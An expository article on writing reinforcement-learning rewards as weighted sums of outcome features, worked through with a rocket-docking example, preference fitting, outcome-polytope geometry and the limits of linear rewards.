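# Writing rewards as weighted outcomes in Markov decision processes

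## Rewards, outcomes and weights

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns from the consequences of its actions. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward over time. A person has to supply the rule that produces these numbers, called the reward function. The algorithm uses no other statement of the objective, so an error in the reward function causes an error in what the agent learns to do.

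Many reward functions are weighted sums. The designer lists the outcomes that matter, such as minutes spent or collisions, finds a way to measure each one, and picks a weight that sets how much each unit counts. The reward is the sum of each measurement times its weight. Shi and Knox (2026) argue for this approach in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. They want people with no training in the field to be able to turn a plain-language task description into a short list of measurements and weights.

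### The decision process

The usual model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process. It consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, a reward, and dynamics, which give the probability of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

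A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. When an agent follows a policy, the resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a process never ends. If every run ends, the designer can set γ to 1 and add the rewards without discounting.

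The dynamics or the policy may be random, so one policy can produce many different trajectories. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is therefore the average return over those trajectories. Solving the problem means finding a policy with the highest possible value.

None of this restricts the form of the reward. In the most general case, the reward is a table with one number for every state-action pair, and this table can be very large.

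### The weighted sum

A linear reward replaces the table with a formula:

r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Each φᵢ is an outcome feature, a number that measures, at each step, something the designer may care about. The weight vector w holds one number per feature. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Adding the features up along a trajectory τ, with discounting if the problem has any, gives the outcome total:

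Φ(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)

The average of Φ over all the trajectories that a policy can produce is the expected outcome vector, μ(π). Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, named it "feature expectations", and much of the literature still uses that term. They also wrote out the short derivation on which everything else rests:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

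= E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

= E[ w·Φ(τ) ]

= w·E[ Φ(τ) ] = w·μ(π)

The top line defines value (E stands for the average), and the next replaces r with the linear reward. Since the same weights apply at every step, they come out of the sum, leaving the outcome total. The last line uses the linearity of expectation, which means that the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages, even when the quantities are correlated. For example, fog may make a drive longer and a crash more likely on the same day, but the average reward is still the average minutes times one weight plus the average number of crashes times another. The derivation requires the weights to stay fixed across steps and runs, and the totals to be finite.

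The value of a policy therefore separates into two parts. The vector μ(π) depends on the policy, the dynamics and the choice of features, while w alone specifies how much each feature matters. Someone who has measured μ for a policy can compute its value under any weight vector without running the policy again. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) compute the same averages from a given state and action onward and call them "successor features". They also note that any reward fits the formula if the reward itself is one of the features, so the formula is informative only if the features are.

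### Three flights to a space station

Stuart Armstrong's post *Goal completion* contains a toy problem small enough to check by hand. A rocket starts at rest 36 squares from a space station and has to dock by reaching it with zero velocity. Each turn, the rocket moves by its current velocity and then accelerates by a whole number from −3 to +3. There is a penalty of 1 for every turn before docking. Accelerating by 2 in either direction makes some passengers uncomfortable and has a penalty of 10. Accelerating by 3 kills some of them and has a penalty of 1000.

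Armstrong's space is a loop of 100 squares, and velocity wraps round in the same way, so there are 10,000 states. With seven actions in each, an arbitrary reward table would have 70,000 entries. Armstrong's reward has four weights. One of them only cancels the cost per turn once the rocket has docked, and ending the flight at the dock makes it unnecessary. That leaves three outcome features (turns, uncomfortable accelerations, lethal accelerations) with weights (−1, −10, −1000). Armstrong also divides the weights by 1012 to keep rewards between −1 and 1, which changes no ranking. Without discounting, three possible flights compare like this:

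| Flight | Acceleration, turn by turn | Squares moved, turn by turn | Outcome total Φ | Score w·Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | +1 six times, then −1 six times | 0+1+2+3+4+5+6+5+4+3+2+1 = 36 | (12, 0, 0) | −12 |
| Hard | +2, +2, 0, +2, +2, −2, −2, −2, −2 | 0+2+4+4+6+8+6+4+2 = 36 | (9, 8, 0) | −89 |
| Violent | +3, +3, +3, 0, −3, −3, −3 | 0+3+6+9+9+6+3 = 36 | (7, 0, 6) | −6007 |

The gentle and hard routes come from *Goal completion*, while the violent route and the three-way comparison are new here. The post gives the length of the gentle flight as thirteen turns in one place and twelve in another, and its update rule yields twelve. The hard route is harsher than necessary, because accelerations of +2, +2, +2, +1, −1, −1, −1, −2, −2 cover the distance in nine turns with five uncomfortable accelerations instead of eight. That flight scores −59, still well below the gentle flight's score.

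Now suppose the rocket carries urgently needed medicine, and the designer raises the penalty for each turn from 1 to 30. The outcome totals don't change, but the gentle flight now scores −360, the hard flight −350 and the violent one −6210. The hard flight now scores higher than the gentle one because of this single change.

The rocket's environment is deterministic, so each flight's expected outcome vector is just its outcome total. If a policy instead tosses a coin at launch to choose between the gentle and hard routes, its expected outcomes are (10.5, 4, 0), which no single flight produces. Under the original weights, the policy's value is −10.5 − 40 = −50.5. This is the midpoint of the two routes' values, −12 and −89, as the derivation requires.

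### Measuring success and prescribing a method

Whether a reward of this kind captures the right objective depends heavily on what its features measure. Outcome features measure how well things went, whereas reward shaping adds reward for behaviour that the designer thinks will lead to success, usually to help the agent learn faster. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, advises designers to "[s]pecify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

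Knox's example is a grid of cells in which an agent should reach a goal cell as quickly as possible. A reward of −1 per step achieves this, because the return is then the negative of the time taken. If the designer instead gives +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step, the agent can step away without penalty, step back for +1, and repeat this forever without reaching the goal. A third version gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. The shortest path is still optimal, which makes the flaw harder to spot. The return now counts moves that the designer considered wrong instead of the time taken, so if the goal moves, or the designer misjudged which way led to it, good moves are penalised.

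All three of these rewards are linear, each with a single feature. Writing a reward as a weighted sum therefore does not by itself exclude shaping, and whoever picks the features has to take care to leave it out.

Decision analysts made much the same distinction long before. Keeney, in *Value-Focused Thinking*, separates fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only because they serve the fundamental ones. For an oil pipeline, following safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which is a means to fewer accidents, which is a means to fewer deaths. Keeney warns against scoring means objectives alongside fundamental ones, because that counts the same benefit twice.

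Double counting can make the worst possible policy look optimal. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states: an ordinary state with no reward, a halfway state with a reward of −1, and a final state with a large reward. The agent can reach the final state only through the halfway state, and after each success it spends a long time back in the ordinary state. Suppose a designer credits the halfway state with a twentieth of the final reward because it leads to the final state. If the time in the ordinary state is long enough, the best policy under this reward stays in the halfway state permanently. Its true average reward is −1 per step, the lowest of any policy.

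Engineers still have a reason to shape rewards, since an agent that is rewarded only on arrival may wander for a very long time before it gets a reward to learn from. Knox lists methods that leave the best policy unchanged under certain assumptions, but adds that people often overlook those assumptions. The best known of these methods is the potential-based shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. Knox recommends writing the outcome-based reward first and keeping any shaping in a separate function, which lets an engineer still check how well the agent does on the real objective.

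The line between ends and means also depends on what people want, and measurement often blurs it further. Keeney observes in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that people who draft air pollution standards tend to look at parts per million, while the public cares about health, visibility and jobs. Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as measurable stand-ins for "minimize collisions". A driver who avoids a collision by braking hard would do badly on either measure.

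### From comparisons to weights

Once the features are in place, somebody has to choose the weights, and people may find it hard to say whether a uncomfortable jolt is worth ten turns or four. They can often say which of two runs they like better. The Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, turns such preference comparisons into numbers. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge picks item i over item j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, and taking w·Φ as the score of a trajectory, gives

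P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(Φ(τ₁) − Φ(τ₂))))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An option that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. To fit the model, we find the weights that make people's actual answers as probable as possible. For instance, a judge who picks the gentle flight over the hard one gives evidence that eight uncomfortable accelerations are worse than three turns. Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change the best policy but makes the predicted answers much more certain, so the overall size of the fitted weights reflects how consistent the judge is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted the same model to comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long, with a neural network in place of a weighted sum. They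 also assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

The model assumes that a judge scores only what happens within the clip, but real judges probably also give credit for what seems likely to happen next. Van Roy blames this for the failure of an agent trained from human comparisons on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent stalled at the top of the ladder. If that explanation is right, judges can bring means objectives back into the reward even when the designer has kept them all out. Outcome features offer some protection, since no weight can reward ladder-climbing if no feature measures it, and this makes it more important to choose the features well.

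### Where the form came from

The two halves of the product w·μ were developed separately. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) covers the half that describes behaviour. Its "successor representation" describes a state by how often the agent is expected to visit each state afterwards under a fixed policy. Multiplying the expected visits to each state by the reward there and adding the results gives the value, which is the formula above with one feature per state. Barreto and colleagues extended the idea to features of any kind.

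The weights came from a different problem, that of inferring a reward that would explain observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) addressed cases with too many states to list by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features and looking for the weights. As Jordan Alexander points out in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. For example, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal.

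In 2004, Abbeel and Ng combined the two halves and avoided the ambiguity. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose expected outcome vector is within a small distance ε of the expert's. If the size of the weight vector is at most 1, the values of the two policies differ by at most ε, whatever the expert's true weights are. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to recover those weights, and Abbeel and Ng state that it may not. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, still teaches the method in this form.

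Keeney's work belongs to decision analysis, where the agents are people and organisations. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), Keeney argued that decision makers should settle what they value before they look at the options. The next step is to choose how to measure their objectives, and Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, complained that people typically put too little thought into it. Decision makers then face trade-offs, such as Keeney's example of whether it is worth 30 million dollars to cut the yearly chance of an offshore platform failing from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. In a weighted sum, answering yes means that avoiding one failure is worth at least 30 billion dollars. Shi and Knox take their procedure for finding objectives from Keeney and their linear reward from the line of work that Ng and Russell began.

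### What advocates claim for the form

One argument for writing a reward as a weighted sum is that a person can read the weights and see how the outcomes trade off against each other. In the rocket example, one uncomfortable acceleration counts as much as ten turns and one lethal acceleration as much as a thousand, so a flight with one lethal acceleration scores higher than a safe flight that takes 1,001 more turns. A reader can spot this in a few seconds and object to it, which would be much harder with a table of 70,000 entries. Shi and Knox give interpretability as one of their reasons for using linear rewards. Published reward functions have more features and messier units than the rocket example, so it is an open question whether people notice such trade-offs in practice.

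The claim about reuse has the firmest mathematical support, because μ(π) does not change when the weights do. Barreto and colleagues describe a factory whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods change, so a new price list is a new w. Re-scoring old policies is then trivial, but finding the best policy for the new prices is harder, and the identity J = w·μ does not solve that problem.

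The remaining claim is that people can specify what they want more easily in this form, and earlier work gives some reason to doubt it. Abbeel and Ng assumed a linear reward for highway driving, with features such as following distance, speed and collisions. They wrote that although they could drive competently, they did not believe they could confidently write down the reward for driving well, so they had the algorithm learn from an expert instead. Listing the features may be no easier than setting the weights. Keeney reports that people typically name only about half of the values that matter to them in a decision, and that the ones they miss are just as important as the ones they name. Shi and Knox hope to get ordinary users past both difficulties with a structured procedure, in which users are repeatedly asked why each objective matters and then make a series of comparisons.

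## What the geometry of expected outcomes shows

Every policy π has an expected outcome vector μ(π), and its value is J(π) = w·μ(π). Together, these vectors form a shape that depends on the dynamics and the features but not on the weights w. The weights define a direction, and finding the best policy means finding the point in the shape that lies furthest in that direction.

### The set of reachable outcomes

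It helps to start with something more detailed than outcomes, namely how often the agent takes each action in each state. Write x(s, a) for the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, counting a visit t steps from now as γᵗ of a visit. These visit frequencies can't be just any numbers. An agent can act in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there, so for every state s

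Σₐ x(s, a) = start(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

where start(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P gives the dynamics. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, derive these equations and note that they are linear in x. Together with the rule that no frequency is negative, they define a convex polytope, which is the many-dimensional version of a solid with flat faces and no dents, like a cube or a pyramid. Every policy gives a point in the polytope, and every point comes from a policy. To recover the policy, divide: the probability of taking action a in state s is x(s, a) as a share of all the visits to s.

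The expected outcome vector is then a sum over the frequencies:

μ(π) = Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) φ(s, a)

A linear formula like this one maps a polytope to another polytope, usually with far fewer dimensions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of dimensions for visit frequencies as the number of states multiplied by one less than the number of actions. The rocket has 10,000 states and seven actions, so its visit frequencies have 60,000 dimensions, while its outcome vectors have three.

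All this requires finitely many states and actions, and either discounting or a limit on how long a run can last. The rocket table has no discounting and nothing forces the rocket to dock, so its set of outcomes is unbounded in the number of turns. This causes no problem when every turn carries a penalty, because the best flight never takes arbitrarily many turns.

"Convex" means that the straight line between any two reachable points is also reachable. Abbeel and Ng reach points on this line by tossing a coin once at the start and following one of the two policies to the end. The coin toss between the gentle and hard flights gave (10.5, 4, 0). A policy that randomises state by state can reach the same point if it uses the right probabilities. The two flights share a state, in which the rocket has moved six squares and has a velocity of 4. A rocket that tosses one coin at launch and another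 in that state can make four different flights, of 12, 11, 10 and 9 turns, with 0, 2, 6 and 8 uncomfortable accelerations respectively. These also average (10.5, 4, 0).

### Corners and cones

Under a linear reward, at least one best policy lies at a corner of the polytope. Any other point is a weighted average of corners, and its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If two corners tie, every point on the line between them is equally good.

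For visit frequencies, the corners are exactly the policies that never randomise. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a short proof. Suppose a policy always picks the same action in a given state, and its frequencies are the average of two other policies' frequencies. Since frequencies can't be negative, both of those policies must have a zero wherever the average does. They therefore never take an action that the original policy avoids, so all three have the same frequencies. Conversely, every corner comes from a policy that doesn't randomise, because every corner is the only best point for some reward, and every reward in a finite process has a best policy that doesn't randomise.

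The rocket has 7¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ policies of this kind, but nearly all of them stop being corners when only outcomes count. If we ignore lethal accelerations for now, the minimum number of uncomfortable accelerations needed to reach the station is 0 in twelve turns, 2 in eleven, 3 in ten and 5 in nine. The rocket cannot reach it in eight. A coin toss between the twelve-turn and ten-turn flights also averages eleven turns, but with only 1.5 uncomfortable accelerations, so the eleven-turn flight is not a corner and no choice of weights makes it optimal.

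A corner μᵢ is optimal for weights w whenever w·(μᵢ − μⱼ) ≥ 0 for every other corner μⱼ. Each inequality restricts w to one side of a hyperplane through the origin, and the weights that satisfy all of them form a cone. This cone contains every positive multiple of any weight vector in it, and every weighted average of any two. So if two people propose different weights that lead to the same best policy, any weighted average of their proposals also leads to that policy.

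Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, drew these shapes for a three-by-three grid with two features. From one of the squares, the reachable set has five corners, each best for different weights, and the policy "always go down" is best for weights of (−1, −1). Researchers who work with several objectives call the set of policies that are each best for some weights a convex coverage set. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) point out in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* that an agent that has every policy in this set already has an optimal policy for any w.

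### Exchange rates and thresholds

A cone contains every positive multiple of its members, so only the direction of w affects how policies rank. Shi and Knox therefore treat the weights as a point on a sphere, which leaves n − 1 free choices for n weights. For the rocket, the two choices are how many extra turns are worth taking to avoid an uncomfortable acceleration and how many are worth taking to avoid a lethal one.

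Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, in *Policy Aggregation*, note that adding the same constant to every reward, like rescaling, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This holds in their setting because the process never ends and every policy collects the constant equally often, but it fails for flights of different lengths. If a designer adds 2 to the reward for every turn before docking, raising it from −1 to +1, the rocket does best by never docking. Alamdari and colleagues also warn that scale matters when someone adds up several people's rewards. Doubling one person's reward does not change that person's preferences, but it can change which policy is best for the group.

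The ratio wᵢ/wⱼ is how many units of outcome j count as much as one unit of outcome i. Under Armstrong's weights, one lethal acceleration counts as much as 100 uncomfortable ones.

Exchange rates lead to thresholds. Take the gentle and hard flights from the rocket table, price a turn at 1 and call the price of an uncomfortable acceleration d. The hard flight saves three turns and adds eight uncomfortable accelerations, so it scores higher only if 8d < 3, which means that an uncomfortable acceleration must cost less than 3/8 of a turn. But there are gentler ways to hurry than the hard flight. Across all the non-lethal flights, the thresholds are these:

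| Price of one uncomfortable acceleration | Best flight | Turns | Uncomfortable accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2/3 of a turn | +1 six times, then −1 six times | 12 | 0 |
| Between 1/2 and 2/3 of a turn | +2, +2, +1, 0, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −2 | 10 | 3 |
| Less than 1/2 of a turn | +2, +2, +2, +1, −1, −1, −1, −2, −2 | 9 | 5 |

A designer can show this table to people who know nothing about reinforcement learning, and they can use it to see which disagreements are worth having. Armstrong's value is set at ten turns. Somebody who thinks five would be fairer has no reason to argue, because the rocket would fly the same way, but a value of about 0.6 would change its flight and is worth arguing over.

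At a weight of 0.45, the table shows that the nine-turn flight with five uncomfortable accelerations beats both the hard flight and the gentle one. The gentle flight also beats the hard one, so a designer who compared only those two would wrongly conclude that the rocket shouldn't hurry. Thresholds depend on which alternatives exist, so changing the dynamics moves them but leaves the exchange rates the same.

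Weights found by an algorithm can be read the same way. One of the two authors drove in Abbeel and Ng's highway simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and their algorithm fitted a policy to each. In the "nice" style, the driver put avoiding collisions first and keeping to the right lane second. The weights behind the chosen policy include −0.0767 for a collision, 0.0318 for the right lane and 0.0078 for the middle lane. Each step in the right lane instead of the middle one therefore adds 0.024 to the reward. At the simulator's ten steps a second, about a third of a second of this makes up for a step spent in collision. The published table lists only six of the fifteen features, and the weights on other distances between cars could shift the figure, but no careful driver would accept anything close to it. Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense, which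 is true of the signs but not of this trade-off. The learned policy nevertheless spent only about one step in 10,000 in collision.

### Small changes and sudden switches

Optimal behaviour can change abruptly when the weights cross a threshold. With the penalty for an uncomfortable acceleration fixed at 10, the gentle flight is best when the penalty for a turn is 14.9, but the ten-turn flight is best when it is 15.1. The passengers go from no uncomfortable accelerations to three, while the best available score falls only from −178.8 to −181.0.

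*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves in general that if no entry in the reward table changes by more than δ, the optimal values change by at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 10δ when γ is 0.9. The optimal policy, however, can change abruptly. Wherever finitely many actions tie for best, Xu constructs a reward arbitrarily close to the original under which only one of them remains optimal, so a policy that chose another is no longer optimal. Adding a bonus for randomness to the reward makes the policy change gradually instead, but it also makes behaviour more random and not quite optimal.

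Karwowski and colleagues show the switch in a process with two states and two actions, small enough to plot in two dimensions. They trained policies on a true reward and on two imperfect substitutes. When the angle between the substitute and the true reward is small, training ends at the corner that maximizes the true reward. Past a critical angle, the policy "snaps to a different endpoint". Even then, performance on the true reward can rise at first and fall only after training reaches the edge of the polytope and turns to follow it.

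How much does a switch cost? Suppose that the true weights are w and the designer writes down w′. Let μ* be the best outcome vector under w, and μ′ the best under w′. Then

w·(μ* − μ′) = (w − w′)·(μ* − μ′) + w′·(μ* − μ′) ≤ (w − w′)·(μ* − μ′)

The last term on the left side of the inequality can't be positive, because μ′ is the best vector under w′. The loss is therefore at most the size of the error in the weights times the distance between the two outcome vectors. If the true penalty for a turn is 14.9 and the designer writes 15.1, the rocket takes the wrong flight and loses 0.2 points. So a sudden switch near a threshold loses little, as long as the features cover everything that matters. If uncomfortable accelerations also injure people and no feature records injuries, going from no such accelerations to three may lose much more than 0.2 points.

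### Matching outcomes instead of finding weights

If the expected outcomes of two policies are close, so are their values. For policies π₁ and π₂ whose outcome vectors lie within a distance ε of each other, and weights of length at most 1,

|w·μ(π₁) − w·μ(π₂)| = |w·(μ(π₁) − μ(π₂))| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π₁) − μ(π₂)‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for length, and the middle step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. This is the Abbeel-Ng bound, although Abbeel and Ng make a slightly stronger assumption, that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give a version in which no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value and the gaps between the outcomes add up to at most ε.

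The bound depends on the weights only through their length, so an agent that matches the expert's outcomes doesn't need to know the expert's weights.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses the corners to find a match. It starts from an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats. When no weights of length 1 give the expert a lead of more than ε, the expert's outcome vector is within ε of the outcome vector of some mixture of the policies found. With k features, a mixture of at most k + 1 policies is enough. Abbeel and Ng's limit on the number of rounds depends on k, the discount and ε, but not on the number of states.

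The driving experiment shows roughly how close the match is. In the "nice" style, the human driver spent 60% of the time in the right lane, 20% in the middle lane and 13% in the left lane, while the learned policy spent 60%, 23% and 9%. Over the six features in the published table, the gap between the two has a length of about 0.05, so under any weights of length 1 on those features, their average rewards per step differ by at most about 0.05. In the "nasty" style, the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. The gap there is about 0.19, mainly because the learned policy spent less time in the middle lane and more in the right lane than the driver did. Abbeel and Ng judged that the algorithm had captured all five styles, but they had no true reward to score the policies with.

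A small ε in the bound is reassuring only if one unit of each outcome matters roughly as much as one unit of any other. Armstrong's weights have a length of about 1,000. If a policy matches the expert except for one lethal acceleration in every hundred flights, the gap in outcomes is only 0.01, but the policy scores 10 points lower on average, the same loss as from ten turns. Dividing the weights by 1,000 satisfies the bound's condition, but the deaths still matter just as much relative to the other outcomes.

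It also covers only the outcomes on the list. Abbeel and Ng show that if the features can't express part of the true reward, the possible loss grows in proportion to that part. *Goal completion* gives an example in which the expert flies gently, but the agent's features record only turns and docking, not discomfort. The agent can match the expert's discounted outcomes exactly by flying to the station in nine turns with probability γ³ and otherwise accelerating at random forever without docking. With γ = 0.9, 27% of the flights never arrive.

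### What comparisons and behaviour reveal about the weights

Some designers do want the weights themselves, and each preference comparison gives them a piece of information. If a person prefers a trajectory with outcome total Φ₁ to one with Φ₂, and a linear reward describes that person's preferences, then

w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂) ≥ 0

This inequality rules out half of the weight space. The boundary passes through the origin and is perpendicular to the difference between the two outcome totals.

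Suppose a passenger prefers the gentle flight, (12, 0, 0), to the hard one, (9, 8, 0). Then 3w₁ − 8w₂ ≥ 0, so an uncomfortable acceleration must be at least 3/8 as bad as a turn. If the same passenger prefers the ten-turn flight with three uncomfortable accelerations to the gentle one, an uncomfortable acceleration is at most 2/3 as bad as a turn. The weights that agree with both answers form the feasible weight region, which Shi and Knox describe as a cone that narrows with each answer. The region in this example still includes the threshold at 1/2, so the designer can't yet tell whether the rocket should take ten turns or nine. Asking the passenger to compare those two flights would decide this, and some algorithms choose their comparisons this way. Neither answer constrains the weight on lethal accelerations, because none of the flights has one.

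Real answers contain mistakes, and a single wrong answer can permanently cut away the true weights. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer makes weights on the wrong side of the cut less likely but not impossible.

Watching an expert is like getting many comparisons at once, since an optimal flight is at least as good as every alternative. But it can only narrow the weights to the cone for that flight, and watching the same flight again adds no information. For the rocket, this cone is very large, because the gentle flight is best whenever an uncomfortable acceleration is at least as bad as 2/3 of a turn and a lethal one is at least as bad as 1.5 turns. The second limit comes from a flight with accelerations of +3, +1, +1, +1, 0, −1, −1, −1 and −3, which saves three turns but includes two lethal accelerations. A pilot who always flies gently may therefore consider a lethal acceleration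 as bad as a thousand turns or only two, and may even consider an uncomfortable acceleration worse than a lethal one.

Armstrong makes the same point in *Goal completion*, arguing that an agent can't learn how accelerations of 2 trade off against accelerations of 3 from an expert who uses neither. He suggests showing the agent extreme cases, such as a rocket carrying urgent medical supplies. The thresholds show why this would help. If a pilot switches from the gentle flight to the ten-turn one just when a turn counts 15 times as much as usual, an uncomfortable acceleration must count as much as ten ordinary turns. Somebody still has to know how much more each turn counts in an emergency. Armstrong also suggests giving the agent some of the exchange rates directly, for instance from actuaries who have already worked out how injury compares with death.

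All of this applies beyond rockets. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins by describing all the rewards that make a given policy optimal.

If an outcome has the same total under every policy, its weight doesn't affect how policies rank, because it adds the same amount to every score. Every flight involves exactly one launch, so weights of −5 and −5 million on launches produce identical rankings. When outcomes always occur together, their separate weights can't be inferred from behaviour. If every turn burns one unit of fuel, for example, behaviour depends only on the sum of the weights on turns and fuel. Karwowski and colleagues give the general rule that only the part of a reward that lies along directions in which visit frequencies can vary affects the ranking. Two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when these parts point in the same direction.

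Weights like these are harmless while the dynamics stay the same. But if the operator later gains the option of cancelling a flight, the number of launches can be zero or one, and a weight that no earlier flight could have tested determines whether the rocket launches.

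## Which preferences a weighted sum can and cannot express

As Barreto and colleagues noted, any reward function becomes a weighted sum if the reward is one of the features. Giving every state-action pair its own feature also works. The rocket would then have 70,000 features, each equal to 1 when the rocket takes one particular action in one particular state and 0 otherwise, and the weights would be the entries of the reward table. A sceptic can therefore object that the linear form is trivial, because it can express any reward function.

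The objection gets stronger if features may depend on everything that has happened so far. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) start from any utility function u that scores whole runs, and pay the agent at each step the amount by which that step raises the score:

r(step) = u(run including this step) − u(run before this step)

For any utility function u, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole run. Bowling and colleagues point out that calculating them generally requires a complete memory of the run.

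A weighted sum has this flexibility only when the designer can choose features to fit the preferences. A designer who commits to three features that people can measure and care about gives up nearly all of it. The weighted sum then implies that nothing else about a run matters and that one more unit of an outcome always counts the same. These assumptions fit only some people's preferences.

### A compromise that no sensible weights choose

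Suppose a planner has one bus and two villages, and rates the service each village gets from 0 to 1. A route through the first village gives (1, 0), a route through the second gives (0, 1), and a slow route through both gives (0.4, 0.4). The planner picks the slow route to avoid leaving either village without a bus.

With weights w₁ and w₂, the slow route scores 0.4(w₁ + w₂). The better of the other two routes scores the larger of the two weights, which is at least 0.5(w₁ + w₂). So if service counts as good for at least one village and bad for neither, the slow route never scores highest. It does score highest with weights of (−1, −1), at −0.8 against −1 for each of the others, but then service counts as harmful, and no service at all scores 0, which is better than every route.

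This causes trouble for anyone who fits weights to comparisons. The planner prefers the slow route to each of the others, which gives

−0.6w₁ + 0.4w₂ ≥ 0 and 0.4w₁ − 0.6w₂ ≥ 0

Adding the two gives w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0. If the planner's preferences are strict, both weights must be negative, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these two answers produces a reward that is highest when no bus runs. If the planner also says that the slow route is better than no service, only weights of zero are consistent with all three answers. This result is useful because it shows that either the planner made a mistake or the features miss something the planner cares about.

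Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give a similar example with a robot taxi. The taxi starts in neighbourhood A with time for three moves. It can give three rides in A, travel to B and give two rides there, or give one ride in each, so its possible ride totals for A and B are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). With any positive weights, (1, 1) scores below at least one of the other two. They suggest scoring the totals by their geometric mean instead, which is 1 for the balanced plan and 0 for the others.

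### Balance on average and balance in every run

The planner could also toss a coin each morning to choose between the two single-village routes. Each village would then get 0.5 on average, which is more than either gets from the slow route. The coin toss may well be the better plan if villagers can save their errands for a day with a bus, but it leaves one village without a bus each day, which matters if people need to reach a clinic daily.

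The planner can score each plan by the lower of the two villages' average service levels, or take the lower level each day and average those.

| Plan | Service on a given day | Weights of 0.5 each | Worse-served village, from average service | Worse-served village each day, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First village only | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second village only | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
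| Slow route | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Because expectation is linear, a weighted sum gives the same result whether the outcomes are weighted before or after taking the expectation, so no weights can express a concern for balance within each day as opposed to balance across the year. Equal weights don't reward balance across the year either, since they rate the coin toss no higher than always serving one village.

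For a nonlinear utility U, the planner has to choose between U(μ), the utility of the average outcomes, and E[U(Φ)], the average utility of each run's outcomes. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) recommends U(μ) when only the average over many runs matters, and E[U(Φ)] when each run matters individually. Peng and colleagues note that a policy can maximise U(μ) and still score zero on E[U(Φ)], and the coin toss is an example.

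### When several objectives reduce to one

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if no weighted sum of the rewards can express a preference, no other Markov reward can either. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, not on earlier ones. Their theorem applies to a fixed environment, several Markov rewards with the same discount, and a rule that ranks all policies using only their values under those rewards. If any single Markov reward produces the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

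A policy's value under any Markov reward is a linear function of its visit frequencies, and the proof relies on this linearity. If two policies have the same expected outcomes, the rule ranks them equally, so they must have equal values under the single reward. A linear function that stays constant whenever k other linear functions do is a weighted sum of those k functions, up to a constant.

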